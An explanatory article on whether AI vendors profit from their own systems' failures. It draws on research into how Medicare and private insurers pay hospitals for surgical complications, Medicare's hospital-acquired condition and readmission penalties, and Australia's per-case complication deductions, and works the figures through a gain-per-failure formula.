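# Making AI companies bear the cost of their own systems' failures

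## How a company can earn money from its own mistakes

When a product or service fails, someone has to pay to fix it, and someone has to live with the damage in the meantime. The company that caused the failure may bear little of either, and may even charge for the repair. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in medicine, manufacturing and accident law. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI companies sell finished work, such as program code or answers to customer complaints, and some of that work is wrong. Contract terms, refund promises, insurance and court judgments determine who pays, which affects how much a company gains from preventing failures.

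American hospitals are one case that researchers have measured. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen, Lane, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2013) used the records of all inpatient surgery in 2010 at a nonprofit system of 12 hospitals in the southern United States to study nine common operations and ten major complications. Of 34,256 patients, 1,820 (5.3%) had at least one complication. The study compared the hospital's contribution margin on each patient, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with the number of patients, such as supplies and nurse staffing. This margin leaves out fixed costs such as the building.

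| Who paid | Share of patients | Margin without complication | Margin with complication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | 40% | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare (federal insurance, mainly for people over 65) | 45% | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |
| All patients | 100% | $7,642 | $15,726 | +$8,084 |

For the few remaining patients, who were on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or paid for themselves, a complication lowered the margin. The mix of insurers was close to that of an average American hospital, which is some reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. However, the data came from one hospital system in one year.

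The blog post *Payments for surgical complications* (2013) stresses that the result does not show that hospitals see complications as desirable. The worry is that they may invest too little in prevention. Hospitals have been slow to adopt effective ways to reduce complications, and according to Infection Control Today's *Study Examines Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (2013), Eappen and colleagues suggested lost revenue as one possible reason. If a hospital earns less because its prevention programme worked, the hospital bears that loss on top of the programme's cost.

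### How insurers pay for a complication

The simplest way to pay a hospital is fee-for-service, in which the insurer pays for each thing the hospital does. As AcademyHealth puts it, providers make more money the more they do. If a wound gets infected, the hospital can bill for more tests, more drugs and perhaps a second operation. Some private contracts pay by the day instead, so the hospital earns more when a complication lengthens the stay.

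In the mid-1980s, Medicare replaced this approach with one payment per hospital stay. The payment is based on the average national cost of treating similar patients, not the cost of treating the particular patient, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The calculation starts from a national base rate, which since 1 October 2026 has been $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital, according to a hospital association's summary, IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Medicare adjusts the rate for local wages and multiplies it by a weight for the patient's diagnosis-related group. It pays twice as much for a group with a weight of 2 as for a group with a weight of 1.

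A complication costs a hospital money but can also raise its payment, because the payment depends on more than why the patient came in. The coders who assign the payment group also consider up to 24 secondary diagnoses, both illnesses the patient already had and problems that developed during the stay. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts 346 basic groups in its *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System*, revised in November 2025. Most are split into two or three levels, depending on whether the patient has a complication or other illness and how serious it is. Major bowel surgery, for example, has three groups, numbered 329 to 331 in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, and a bowel patient who catches pneumonia on the ward can move from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid. Each additional 1.0 of weight adds about $7,389 to the payment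 before local adjustments.

When a hospital stay costs over $49,346 more than Medicare's normal payment, Medicare pays 80% of the cost beyond that point. The hospital still bears the first $49,346, so the extra payment reduces its loss without making the stay profitable.

In an editorial accompanying the Eappen study, the economist Uwe Reinhardt argued that the fixed payment had largely kept Medicare from rewarding hospitals for avoidable mistakes, and that on this evidence Medicare might be a smarter payer than private insurers. The gap of $1,749 for Medicare, against $39,017 for private insurers, supports his view, at least for these hospitals. *Public and private payment of hospital complications*, published by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reproduces long passages of the editorial.

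### Whether the hospitals really gained

The result reversed in the same study when Eappen and colleagues subtracted fixed costs as well. Hospitals then made an average of $1,013 on each patient without complications and lost an average of $6,422 on each patient with them. The whole reversal comes from the accounting. The difference between the margins before and after fixed costs shows that the accounts assigned $22,148 of fixed cost to each patient with a complication and $6,629 to each patient without one.

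Most later studies have found that hospitals lose money when complications occur. *Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues*, by Haidar, Vazquez and Medic, examined 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020 for five kinds of operation. Payment roughly doubled when a complication occurred, from $16,641 to $34,664, but estimated cost rose further, from $16,158 to $39,357, turning a surplus of $483 into a loss of $4,693. In bowel surgery, complications moved patients into better-paid groups and raised the average payment from $19,148 to $43,897, but hospitals still lost about $5,000 on each patient with a complication. The gap hardly changed when the researchers matched each patient who had a complication to a similar one who had none. All three researchers work for Philips, which sells equipment to hospitals and has an interest in persuading them that prevention saves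 money. Still, their result agrees with the second half of the Eappen study. *From morbidity reduction to cost-effectiveness* found a similar pattern in liver surgery, where payment rose from €16,905 to €23,901 with severe complications and profit fell by a median of €6,640.

Researchers who studied 5,120 surgical episodes at the University of Michigan also found the opposite of Eappen's main result. RevCycleIntelligence reported that they attributed the difference to the use of contribution margin, which ignores fixed costs.

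A second objection is that patients with complications occupy beds that other paying patients could use. Eli Perencevich, an infectious disease physician, argued in The Health Care Blog's *Why Surgical Complications May Actually Hurt Profits Despite What You've Just Read* (2013) that a patient with a complication stays about 11 days longer, and that one extra admission in that time would be enough to offset the gain. On average that is nearly right, since an ordinary patient brings in $7,642 and the average gain from a complication was $8,084. The argument is less convincing for privately insured patients, for whom the gain was $39,017. Eleven days is room for perhaps three short stays, and three ordinary patients would bring in only about $23,000. Eappen and colleagues had acknowledged the problem but thought that only a small percentage of hospitals were full enough for it to matter.

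The right margin depends on the decision. A hospital with empty beds that is setting next year's budget must pay for its building whatever happens, so the contribution margin is the relevant number. Over ten years it can close a wing or fill it, so fixed costs count too. Complications in privately insured patients were therefore probably profitable in the short run for hospitals with empty beds, while complications in Medicare patients probably brought somewhere between a very small gain and a loss.

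### The gain per failure

All these disagreements concern a few quantities, and it helps to write them down. Let G be the gain per failure, meaning what a company earns or loses, all payments counted, each time its product fails:

G = (r − k) − dT − B

Here r is the fee the company receives for repairing its own failure, and k is what the repair costs it. T is what the company must give back or pay out because of the failure, d is the chance that anyone traces the failure to the company, and B is the future business it loses. If G is positive, the company does better when its product fails. Haidar, Vazquez and Medic's Medicare figures give r = $18,022 and k = $23,199, so r − k is −$5,177. The dispute over fixed costs and empty beds is about the value of k.

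AI failures usually involve more parties than a hospital and its patient. The vendor is the company that builds or sells an AI system, or sells the work the system does. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system with its own customers, patients or staff, and is sometimes the same company as the vendor. The customer pays for the product or service, and a third party is anyone else the failure harms. Suppose a software company sells a bank an AI system that handles payment queries. The software company is the vendor, the bank is the deployer, and the bank's account holders are its customers. A shopkeeper who banks elsewhere and never receives a payment because the system failed is a third party. The bank is also the software company's customer, so the formula can apply twice, once to each seller, with different numbers.

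A simpler case has only two parties. A vendor's AI agent writes the checkout page for an online shop. The page has a fault, and the shop loses $500 in sales before anyone notices. The vendor charges $20 for the repair and spends $8 on computing to make it. For simplicity, this example assumes the shop stays with the vendor whatever happens, so B = 0. Any refund of the $20 counts as part of T.

| Rule | Calculation | Vendor's gain per failure | Shop's loss |
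|---|---|---|---|
| Paid repair | 12 − 0 | +$12 | $520 |
| Free repair | 12 − 20 | −$8 | $500 |
| Free repair and full compensation | 12 − 520 | −$508 | $0 |
| The same, with d = 0.5 | 12 − 0.5 × 520 | −$248 | $260 on average |

The first three rows assume that someone traces every failure to the vendor. In every row the two parties together lose $508 ($500 in lost sales and $8 of computing), and the rule only determines how they split that loss.

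Free repair removes the vendor's reward for failing, but the vendor still bears only $8 of a $508 loss, less than 2%. If extra testing cost the vendor $50 for each fault it prevented, the testing would plainly be worth doing, but a vendor that only repairs for free would lose $42 per prevented fault. Under full compensation, the vendor would run the tests even if half the failures went untraced, because each prevented fault would still save it $248. With half untraced, though, it would turn down a $300 test that saved everyone together $508.

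Free repair stops a vendor from profiting from its own faults only if enough of them are traced to it. If only half are, the promise of free repair costs the vendor $10 on average against a margin of $12, so it still gains $2 each time its product fails. With these numbers, the vendor loses money on its faults only if it admits, or someone proves, more than 60% of them.

### Four ways to change what the company pays

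Most attempts to make companies bear the cost of their failures work on T.

Under a nonpayment rule, the buyer does not pay to repair a failure the seller caused. In the formula, this sets T equal to the repair fee, as in the free-repair row of the table. Medicare adopted such a rule in 2008 for complications it considers preventable. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes* lists 14 conditions the rule covers, including objects left inside a patient after surgery.

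A penalty cuts the seller's other income when the buyer judges its failure rate too high. Medicare withholds up to 3% of a hospital's base operating payments for excess readmissions, and 1% of all inpatient payments from the quarter of hospitals with the worst rates of preventable conditions. These penalties can far exceed any one repair fee. But they depend on a measured rate, which a hospital can lower by recording its patients as sicker than before, a practice called upcoding.

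A warranty is a seller's voluntary promise to repair, refund or compensate if the product falls short. T is whatever the promise covers, which may be the $20 or the full $520. Economists also see a warranty as a signal of reliability, since the promise costs less for a company whose product seldom breaks.

Under liability, the law sets T. A court makes the company pay for the harm, usually after the victim shows that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness, so d depends only on connecting the harm to the product. The economic theory of accident law is largely about which of these two rules leads companies to take the right amount of care. Liability is the only one of the four that routinely covers third parties, who have no contract that could include a promise and no bill they could refuse to pay.

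### The case for leaving it to the market

A sceptic would say that competition already makes companies bear the cost of their mistakes. *Payments for surgical complications* observes that customers do not expect to pay when a car mechanic cuts a hose by mistake, and that if they think a garage overcharges them, they go somewhere else next time. Similarly, MedCity News notes that a badly run factory spends more per unit on rework and scrap and may go out of business, whereas hospitals have traditionally been paid for theirs. On this view, hospitals are the exception, and an AI vendor with competitors looks more like the factory.

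The checkout example gives this view some support, because B has to be only a little over $12 to cancel the reward for failing. If each customer is worth $100 in future profit, losing one customer for every eight failures is enough. The Eappen study is not evidence against this view, because it measured the margin on a single hospital stay and so could not have detected patients or surgeons who went elsewhere afterwards.

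But removing the reward is not enough to make the vendor take the whole $508 into account. For that, each failure would have to cost it $520 in future business, more than five times what that customer is worth. Customers can also punish only the failures they recognise. The same blog post concedes that a car owner may be unable to tell sloppy work from an old fault that the mechanic could not have foreseen. A surgical patient is in a worse position, since an insurer usually pays most of the bill and the patient may never learn whether the infection was avoidable. The shop in the example might notice a fall in sales and blame the weather. A third party, such as the shopkeeper whose payment went missing, has no business to take elsewhere, so B works only if the bank's own customers hear about the failure and care.

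## Medicare stops paying for infections and injuries acquired in hospital

Congress acted against extra payments for complications several years before Eappen and colleagues measured how much a complication was worth to a hospital. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 required the health secretary to choose conditions that would no longer raise a hospital's payment if the patient developed them during the stay. According to CMS, each condition had to be costly or common, move the patient into a better-paid group as a secondary diagnosis, and be reasonably preventable by following evidence-based guidelines.

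CMS began with ten categories on 1 October 2008, and its *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* now lists 14. They include deep pressure ulcers, falls and transfusions of the wrong blood type. Most of the research concerns two others, urinary infections from bladder catheters and bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, often called line infections. Pneumonia is not on the list, although hospital patients often catch it. Because the rule changes the fixed payment per stay, it doesn't apply to hospitals that Medicare pays in other ways. CMS exempts cancer hospitals, long-term care hospitals, small rural hospitals with "critical access" status and hospitals in Maryland, which has its own payment system.

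### How Medicare reprices a claim

Medicare has to know whether the patient already had the condition on arrival. Hospitals have therefore had to attach a present-on-admission flag to the diagnoses on each claim since October 2007, a year before the payment rule began, according to CMS's *Present on Admission (POA) Indicator Reporting* (2008). The hospital's own coders choose the flag from the medical record. Y means the patient arrived with the condition, N means it developed later, U means the record has too little information to decide, and W means the doctor cannot tell. Medicare pays the higher rate for a listed condition flagged Y or W and withholds it for one flagged N or U, according to *Present on Admission Indicators*, a guide from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims.

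If a listed condition carries an N or a U, Medicare ignores that diagnosis and assigns the payment group based on the rest of the claim. The hospital still receives payment for the stay and loses only the increase the condition would have caused.

Major bowel surgery, for example, has three payment groups. Suppose their weights are 1.7, 2.5 and 5.0 (round numbers for illustration) and each 1.0 of weight is worth $7,389. A catheter-related urinary infection counts as an ordinary complication and pneumonia as a major one.

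| What the claim shows | Payment without the rule | Payment with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No complication | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Catheter infection, flagged N | $18,500 | $12,600 |
| Catheter infection, flagged Y | $18,500 | $18,500 |
| Catheter infection, flagged N, and another ordinary complicating illness | $18,500 | $18,500 |
| Catheter infection, flagged N, and pneumonia | $36,900 | $36,900 |

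The hospital loses money only in the second row, where the infection is the sole reason for the higher payment. This is less likely for sicker patients, and very sick patients are the ones who spend weeks with catheters in place. In the last row, Medicare pays in full even if the patient also caught the pneumonia on the ward.

### Why little money was at stake

*Medicare Non-Payment of Hospital-Acquired Infections* (Peasah, McKay and colleagues, 2013) summarises two estimates of hospitals' likely losses, both made by applying the new rule to old hospital records. McNair and colleagues used California's 2006 discharges and estimated that the state's hospitals would lose between $92,000 and $227,000 a year in total. Nationally, that would be $1.1 million to $2.7 million, or less than $1,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 hospitals the rule covers. McNutt and colleagues estimated a loss of about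 $50 million a year for 86 academic medical centres. They used the records of all patients, not only those on Medicare, and found that about 4% had at least one of the eight conditions they checked.

Later evidence from real claims fits the low estimate much better. Calderwood and colleagues (2018) examined Medicare claims from 2007 to 2011 for the two catheter infections and found that hospitals seldom billed for them. After the rule began, hospitals flagged more than four-fifths of the billed infections as present on admission, a much larger share than before. Even when the flag showed that the hospital was responsible, the rule changed the payment in fewer than one case in ten.

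Part of the reason is the way hospitals write records. Coders may use only what a doctor, physician assistant or nurse practitioner has documented, so an infection that appears only in the nursing notes never reaches the claim. If the doctor writes "urinary infection" without mentioning the catheter, the coder records an ordinary urinary infection. That diagnosis is not on Medicare's list, so it still raises the payment, without anyone having cheated.

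Hospitals can also game the flag, although the evidence of this is harder to interpret because some patients do arrive with infections, from nursing homes or earlier stays, and a careful hospital will record them. Peasah and colleagues cite interviews with 36 infection-prevention specialists, some of whom reported more urine testing at admission after the rule began. A positive test on arrival protects the hospital's payment, whether or not the patient is ill. Many older people carry bacteria in their urine without harm, so the extra tests can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

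Prevention costs money. In the gain-per-failure formula, d was small and the repair fee at risk was often zero, so a hospital that looked only at this rule would have had little reason to hire an extra infection nurse. Still, in a survey of chief executives that Peasah and colleagues cite, 70% planned to invest in new technology to lower infection rates. Publicity and embarrassment may have mattered more to them than the deduction.

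### Whether infections fell

The best-known test of the rule is *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012). It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a policy and checks whether later figures depart from it. Because infections can fall for reasons unrelated to payment, the study also tracked pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not target. If the rule worked, the two catheter infections should have dropped below their earlier trends, and the pneumonia should not have.

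The data covered 398 hospitals or health systems from January 2006 to March 2011. Rates of all three infections had been declining long before the rule took effect in October 2008, and the declines continued at about the same pace afterward. Relative to the earlier trend, the rate after the rule was 1.00 times the predicted level for line infections (P=0.97), 1.03 times for catheter urinary infections (P=0.08), and 0.99 times for pneumonia, which the rule did not target (P=0.52). Hospitals with a large share of Medicare patients, which had the most to lose, did no better than the others.

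Lee and colleagues took their counts from the National Healthcare Safety Network, the infection-tracking system of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Infection-prevention staff identify the infections they report by applying standard definitions to laboratory results and patient charts rather than billing records, so changes in billing codes don't affect the counts. However, the hospitals in the study were already tracking infections before the rule and may have been more careful than average.

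Peasah and colleagues used billing records instead and found a decline. They chose Florida because its hospitals already had to report whether a condition was present on admission. After October 2008, the odds that a recorded line infection was hospital-acquired fell by 43%, while for catheter urinary infections the change was not significant. But 43% describes a share of infections. It does not describe the number of patients who caught one. Multiplying the study's infection rates by its hospital-acquired shares gives the approximate number per 100,000 admissions:

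| Infection | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Line infection, acquired in hospital | 144 | 135 |
| Line infection, present on admission | 96 | 165 |
| Catheter urinary infection, acquired in hospital | 38 | 50 |
| Catheter urinary infection, present on admission | 82 | 110 |

Line infections that hospitals attributed to themselves fell by only about 6%. Most of the change in the share came from a rise of about 70% in infections that hospitals recorded as present on admission. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so would more testing at admission, or coders getting used to the billing code for line infections. That code was new in late 2007, so the researchers had only four quarters of data from before the rule.

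Peasah and colleagues thought relabelling played a limited role. An audit for CMS had found the flag accurate for 97% of line infections and 94% of catheter urinary infections. They also reasoned that coders would mainly relabel Medicare patients' infections, since the rule applied only to them, and the fall among Medicare patients was not significant. But if there was no clear improvement among the patients whose infections could cost the hospital money, it is hard to credit the rule with the improvement among other patients.

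Two other studies found declines. One, by Thirukumaran and colleagues (2017), used New York discharge records and found that rates of some conditions fell more in hospitals that relied more heavily on Medicare. The comparison is sensible, but the records are billing records, and the hospitals that relied most on Medicare also had the strongest reason to change their coding.

Waters and colleagues (2015) are harder to dismiss because they used a national database of nursing quality that does not depend on claims. They estimated that the rule improved the trend in both types of catheter infection by roughly a tenth but had no significant effect on pressure ulcers or injuries from falls. The choice between billing codes and infection counts therefore explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

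The payment rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of other efforts to reduce infections around the same time. The Keystone project had already cut line infections sharply by having staff wash their hands, clean the skin with chlorhexidine and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and researchers at Johns Hopkins University spread a related programme to ten states in 2008 and nationwide in 2009 and 2010. The programme reported a 40% reduction in line infections across 1,100 intensive care units. Several states, including Florida, also began to require hospitals to report infection rates. Without a comparison to outcomes the rule did not target, it is easy to mistake the effects of these efforts for the effect of the rule. Lee and colleagues are probably close to the truth, and if the rule did lower infections, the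 effect was small.

### A penalty for the worst quarter

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a much larger penalty, the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which began in October 2014 and cuts payments by 1% for the worst quarter of hospitals. The cut applies to payments for every Medicare patient that year, including those who had no complication. The penalties exceed $300 million a year, according to *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025). That is around $400,000 for the average penalised hospital, and more than a hundred times the national loss that McNair and colleagues expected from the 2008 rule. The 2008 rule and the penalty now both apply, and the Virginia Department of Health reports that CMS's final rule of August 2026 keeps the penalty for fiscal year 2027.

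CMS calculates the score from six measures. Five are infection rates from the Safety Network: line infections, catheter urinary infections, surgical infections after colon operations and abdominal hysterectomies, bloodstream infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA, and the gut infection *Clostridium difficile*. For each, CMS divides the number of infections by the number it predicts for a hospital of that kind, so 1.0 means the hospital had as many infections as predicted. The sixth measure, PSI 90, comes from billing records and combines complications such as pressure ulcers, blood clots after surgery and postoperative sepsis into a single number.

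To stop one extreme result from dominating the score, CMS raises values below the 5th percentile to the 5th and lowers values above the 95th to the 95th. It then converts each result into a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations. The total score is the mean of the six z-scores, and a higher score is worse. In an example from CMS, the measures contribute −0.0566, −0.1283, −0.3076, 0.3246, 0.1184 and −0.0287, for a total of −0.0782. Each figure is one-sixth of a z-score, so this hospital did almost two standard deviations worse than average on one measure and almost two better on another. Its total is below the 75th percentile, so it pays no penalty.

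A hospital just above that percentile loses 1% of its payments, as does the worst hospital in the country, and the best hospital gets no more than one just below the threshold. Economists call such a threshold a cliff. The cost of one more infection depends on how close the hospital is to it. If a hospital receives $50 million a year from Medicare, the penalty would be $500,000. If that hospital is close to the threshold, and one more infection raises its chance of crossing by one percentage point, the infection costs it $5,000 on average. For a hospital far from the threshold on either side, one more infection costs close to nothing.

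The penalty threshold also depends on how other hospitals perform, so if every hospital halved its infections, a quarter of them would still be penalized. According to the California Hospital Association, when several hospitals tie at the threshold, CMS adjusts it so that no more than 25% are penalized.

The financial effect also comes late. For the penalties that began in October 2017, CMS used billing data from July 2014 to September 2015 and infection data from 2015 and 2016. A manager who cut infections in early 2015 therefore waited more than two and a half years to see any effect on revenue.

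### How much of the score is luck

Infections are rare in any one hospital, so good or bad luck can change its rank. AHA (2018), the trade association for American hospitals, worked with a consultancy and found that only 40.6% of the 768 hospitals penalised in the previous year had scores that differed from the threshold by more than chance could explain. The association is not a neutral judge, because hospitals pay these penalties. But chance will affect who is penalised whenever a sharp cut-off is applied to noisy data, so some hospitals that escaped a penalty were probably no better than some that paid.

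Changes to the scoring formula also changed which hospitals were penalised. In *Measurement matters*, Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021) scored the same performance data for 1,704 hospitals in 14 states with the methods that CMS used for fiscal years 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018. Each method penalised 426 hospitals. The 2015 and 2016 methods had 95% of these hospitals in common, the 2016 and 2017 methods 40%, and the 2017 and 2018 methods 46%. Only 15% were penalised under all four.

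The main cause was the weighting within PSI 90. Early versions weighted complications by how often they happened, so accidental puncture during surgery, which is common and often minor, made up as much as 49% of the composite. The 2018 version also took account of harm, which cut the weight of accidental puncture to under 1% and raised that of respiratory failure after surgery from zero to 31%. The newer weights are easier to defend, but CMS generally announced such changes after the period being scored had ended, when hospitals could no longer respond. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the turnover in the real programme, because about 60% of the penalised hospitals in the sample had no infection data and their scores depended on PSI 90 alone.

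IHPI (2020), the University of Michigan's health policy institute, concluded in a policy brief that the measures are not reliable or valid enough for the purpose. CMS has since changed the score again, and all six measures now count equally. But Holmes, Boston and Taylor (2026), in an abstract with the unrelated title *Validation of an Internal Infection Control Chatbot*, found that PSI 90, which is calculated from hospitals' own bills, remained the strongest predictor of a penalty among 3,082 hospitals in fiscal year 2025. An increase of one standard deviation in PSI 90 multiplied the odds of a penalty by about 11, compared with roughly 8.5 for catheter urinary infections and for *C. difficile*. This is probably because small hospitals often have too few cases for some infection measures, and CMS averages the remaining measures, which gives PSI 90 more weight.

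### Whether the penalty made patients safer

Researchers can test whether the penalty makes hospitals safer by comparing hospitals just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Luck helps determine which side of the line these hospitals fall on, so the two groups are nearly the same except that only one is penalised. If the penalty works, the penalised hospitals should improve more afterwards.

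Sankaran and colleagues (2019) used this method in the *BMJ* to study the first year of penalties, covering 15.5 million hospital episodes at 3,238 hospitals. Across all these hospitals, the rate of the targeted conditions was 2.72 per 1,000 episodes at penalised hospitals and 2.06 at the rest. Comparing hospitals near the line, they estimated that the penalty reduced the rate by 0.16 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more. Readmissions within 30 days fell by an estimated 0.36 percentage points and deaths by 0.04, but neither change was statistically significant.

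The interval is wide enough to include a fall of almost a fifth in the targeted conditions, so the study rules out a dramatic effect but does not prove that the penalty had none. A policymaker would also want to know whether the threat of a penalty made all the hospitals more careful. The study could not detect this because it compares hospitals that paid with hospitals that narrowly avoided paying, and both groups would have improved together.

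A registry of surgery at 73 Michigan hospitals recorded 133 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 discharges before Medicare's penalty programme and 122 after, a drop of 8%, according to IHPI's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*. After allowing for other trends, the researchers found no significant link between the drop and the programme. Gai's literature review counts a national study, *Changes in Hospital Acquired Conditions and Mortality* by Arntson, Dimick and colleagues (2019), among those that did find reductions.

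The most recent studies disagree in the same way. Wood and colleagues (2024) followed 2,896 hospitals from 2013 to 2020 and found that conditions fell significantly after the penalty began. Gai points out that some of the scores may be inaccurate and that the study had little data from before the programme, which makes it hard to know whether rates were already falling.

Gai's own study used a national sample of Medicare patients from 2012 to September 2015 to compare infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count towards the score, with infections after four groups of operations that do not. The estimated effects ranged from 2.9 fewer to 4.2 more infections per 1,000 discharges, and none was statistically significant. The data include only one year of penalties, and if a hospital had made all its operating theatres cleaner, infections would have fallen in both groups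 and the comparison would have shown no effect.

The result also depended on the choice of billing codes. Under the definitions Gai preferred, there were 109 to 166 infections per 1,000 discharges after colon surgery. A narrower set of codes gave only 30 to 46, and with those codes the penalty appeared to prevent 5 to 8 of them. Gai trusts the broader codes because the narrow ones omit diagnoses that earlier researchers had used to identify these infections. That is reasonable, but the evidence is not strong in either direction, because the estimated effect changes from nothing to a sizeable benefit depending on the codes used.

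*Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* (2020) used Safety Network data and found no significant difference between safety-net hospitals, which treat many low-income patients, and other hospitals in how infection rates changed when the penalties started. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that the penalties worked better where money was tight, though some of its estimates were very imprecise. For infections after colon surgery, the interval for the immediate change ran from about half the odds to more than seven times the odds.

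### Hospitals that look harder find more

All these measures count only the complications that somebody found. A clot in a leg vein may cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans many patients will find clots that another hospital misses. Researchers call this surveillance bias. Bilimoria and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2013) found that hospitals that ordered the most scans reported more than twice the rate of clots after surgery as hospitals that ordered the fewest. Hospitals that followed recommended clot prevention more closely did not have lower rates. These clots count toward PSI 90, with a weight of 20% in the 2018 version and as much as 36% before it.

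The same bias can affect the infection measures. A laboratory can confirm a urinary infection only if someone orders a culture. Since 2014 a hospital has been able to lower its score by preventing infections or by ordering fewer cultures, and the score does not show which it did. The Safety Network's counts were a good check on the 2008 rule partly because Medicare's payments did not depend on them. Under the penalty, payments do depend on them, so researchers should treat the counts with more caution.

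The list of penalised hospitals is at least consistent with this bias. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues cite evidence that penalised hospitals had more accreditations for quality, offered more advanced services and did better on other quality measures. Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, checked whether CMS's changes to the score in 2018 and 2019 had altered the picture. In fiscal year 2020 the penalty fell on 771 of 3,117 hospitals:

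| Type of hospital | Share penalised |
|---|---|
| No teaching | 21.7% |
| Major teaching | 36.6% |
| Very major teaching | 55.8% |
| Top-level trauma centre | 48.7% |
| Safety-net | 32.7% |
| Not safety-net | 22.1% |

After Serpa and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, top-level trauma centres still had about twice the odds of a penalty, and safety-net hospitals had 1.4 times the odds. Among hospitals penalised in 2020 with a 2021 result available, 40 of 48 very major teaching hospitals were penalised again, compared with 252 of 432 non-teaching hospitals.

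That persistence is evidence against pure luck. One possible explanation is that large teaching hospitals test more. Another is that they take the hardest cases, and the adjustment for patients' illness may not fully account for that, a problem that also affects Medicare's readmission penalties. Or their patients, who are treated by many different staff, may suffer more preventable harm. Serpa and colleagues had no direct measure of testing or of true harm, so they could not tell these explanations apart. If the first two explain most of the gap, the programme takes money from hospitals that serve poorer and sicker patients for reasons unrelated to safety.

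### A deduction on every case

Australia tried a design that avoids several of these faults. On 1 July 2018 its 692 public hospitals began to lose funding for 13 kinds of hospital-acquired complication. The list is broader than Medicare's and includes common problems such as delirium, heart complications and hospital-acquired infections in general. Funders deduct the extra cost of the complication from the payment for each case, adjusting for the patient's age and other illnesses. There is no threshold or ranking, so every recorded complication costs the hospital money. In a "shadow year" before the deductions took effect, funders calculated them and shared them with the states for checking.

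Slawomirski, Otahal and colleagues (2025), in *Financial penalty associated with a decline in hospital-acquired complications in Australia*, analysed almost 20 million hospital stays of more than one day between 2014 and mid-2021. The period included a shadow year, when hospitals could see the cost of complications but did not yet pay it. The raw share of stays with at least one listed complication was 5.4% before the shadow year, 4.9% during it and 4.0% afterwards. The researchers estimated that complications fell 17% relative to the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 12% to 22%), and a second statistical model gave 26%. Most of the improvement came during the shadow year.

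They also checked for the relabelling that complicates the Florida results. If coders had hidden complications by flagging them as present on admission, the number of such flags should have jumped. It did not, and its rising trend turned downwards. The use of possible substitute codes fell slightly when the policy began but crept up afterwards.

The case for the Australian rule is still weaker than the 17% suggests. The rule started everywhere on the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected hospitals for comparison and used other hospital-acquired diagnoses instead. Most of their models for these diagnoses fitted badly. The one that fitted showed a fall of about 5%, which suggests that the targeted complications improved more than the rest. The pandemic disrupted the last 18 months of the study period, and Slawomirski and colleagues think that several policies and safety campaigns contributed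 to the improvement. All the figures come from the hospitals' own coded records, with no separate infection count like the one Lee and colleagues had.

Australia's deductions were modest, at about 1% of hospital funding over the first three years. A penalised American hospital also loses 1%, but Australian hospitals lose funding in proportion to the complications they record.

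## Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions

The Affordable Care Act also created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, whose penalties started in October 2012, two years before those for hospital-acquired conditions. Medicare cuts a hospital's payments if too many of its patients return to hospital soon after going home. The cut grows with the number of failures, as Australia's deductions do, whereas the penalty for hospital-acquired conditions is a flat 1% for the worst-performing quarter of hospitals.

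Because Medicare pays once per stay, a hospital that discharges a heart patient too early, or without explaining the new pills, receives a second payment if the patient comes back. Many readmissions are nobody's fault, but rates vary widely between hospitals, and clearer discharge instructions and better contact with the patient's own doctor can lower them, according to *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, a brief from the health policy research group KFF.

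### What counts as a readmission

Medicare counts a readmission when a patient enters any hospital as an inpatient within 30 days of discharge, whatever the reason. If a heart failure patient is readmitted with a broken hip three weeks after discharge, that counts. Since the programme's second year, CMS has excluded planned returns, such as a scheduled heart procedure. A readmission counts against the hospital that discharged the patient, even if a different hospital provides the second stay and is paid for it.

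At first the programme covered patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. CMS added planned hip and knee replacements and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) in October 2014, and coronary bypass surgery in October 2016. The largest possible cut was 1% of a hospital's base operating payments in the first year and 2% in the second, and it has been 3% since October 2014. A condition counts towards the penalty only if the hospital treated at least 25 such patients in the measurement period, which has usually been three years.

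This rule brings d, the chance in the gain-per-failure formula that anyone traces the failure to the company, close to 1. Medicare finds readmissions in the claims that hospitals send it, whereas a hospital's own coders decide whether an infection was present on admission. To improve its score without improving care, a hospital has to make its patients look sicker on paper or treat returning patients without formally admitting them.

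### How Medicare calculates the penalty

For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio. This is the hospital's adjusted number of readmissions divided by the number an average hospital would have had with the same kinds of patients, so a ratio above 1 is worse than average. The adjusted number blends the hospital's actual readmissions with the national average. The average counts for more at smaller hospitals, because otherwise a few unlucky cases could produce a large penalty.

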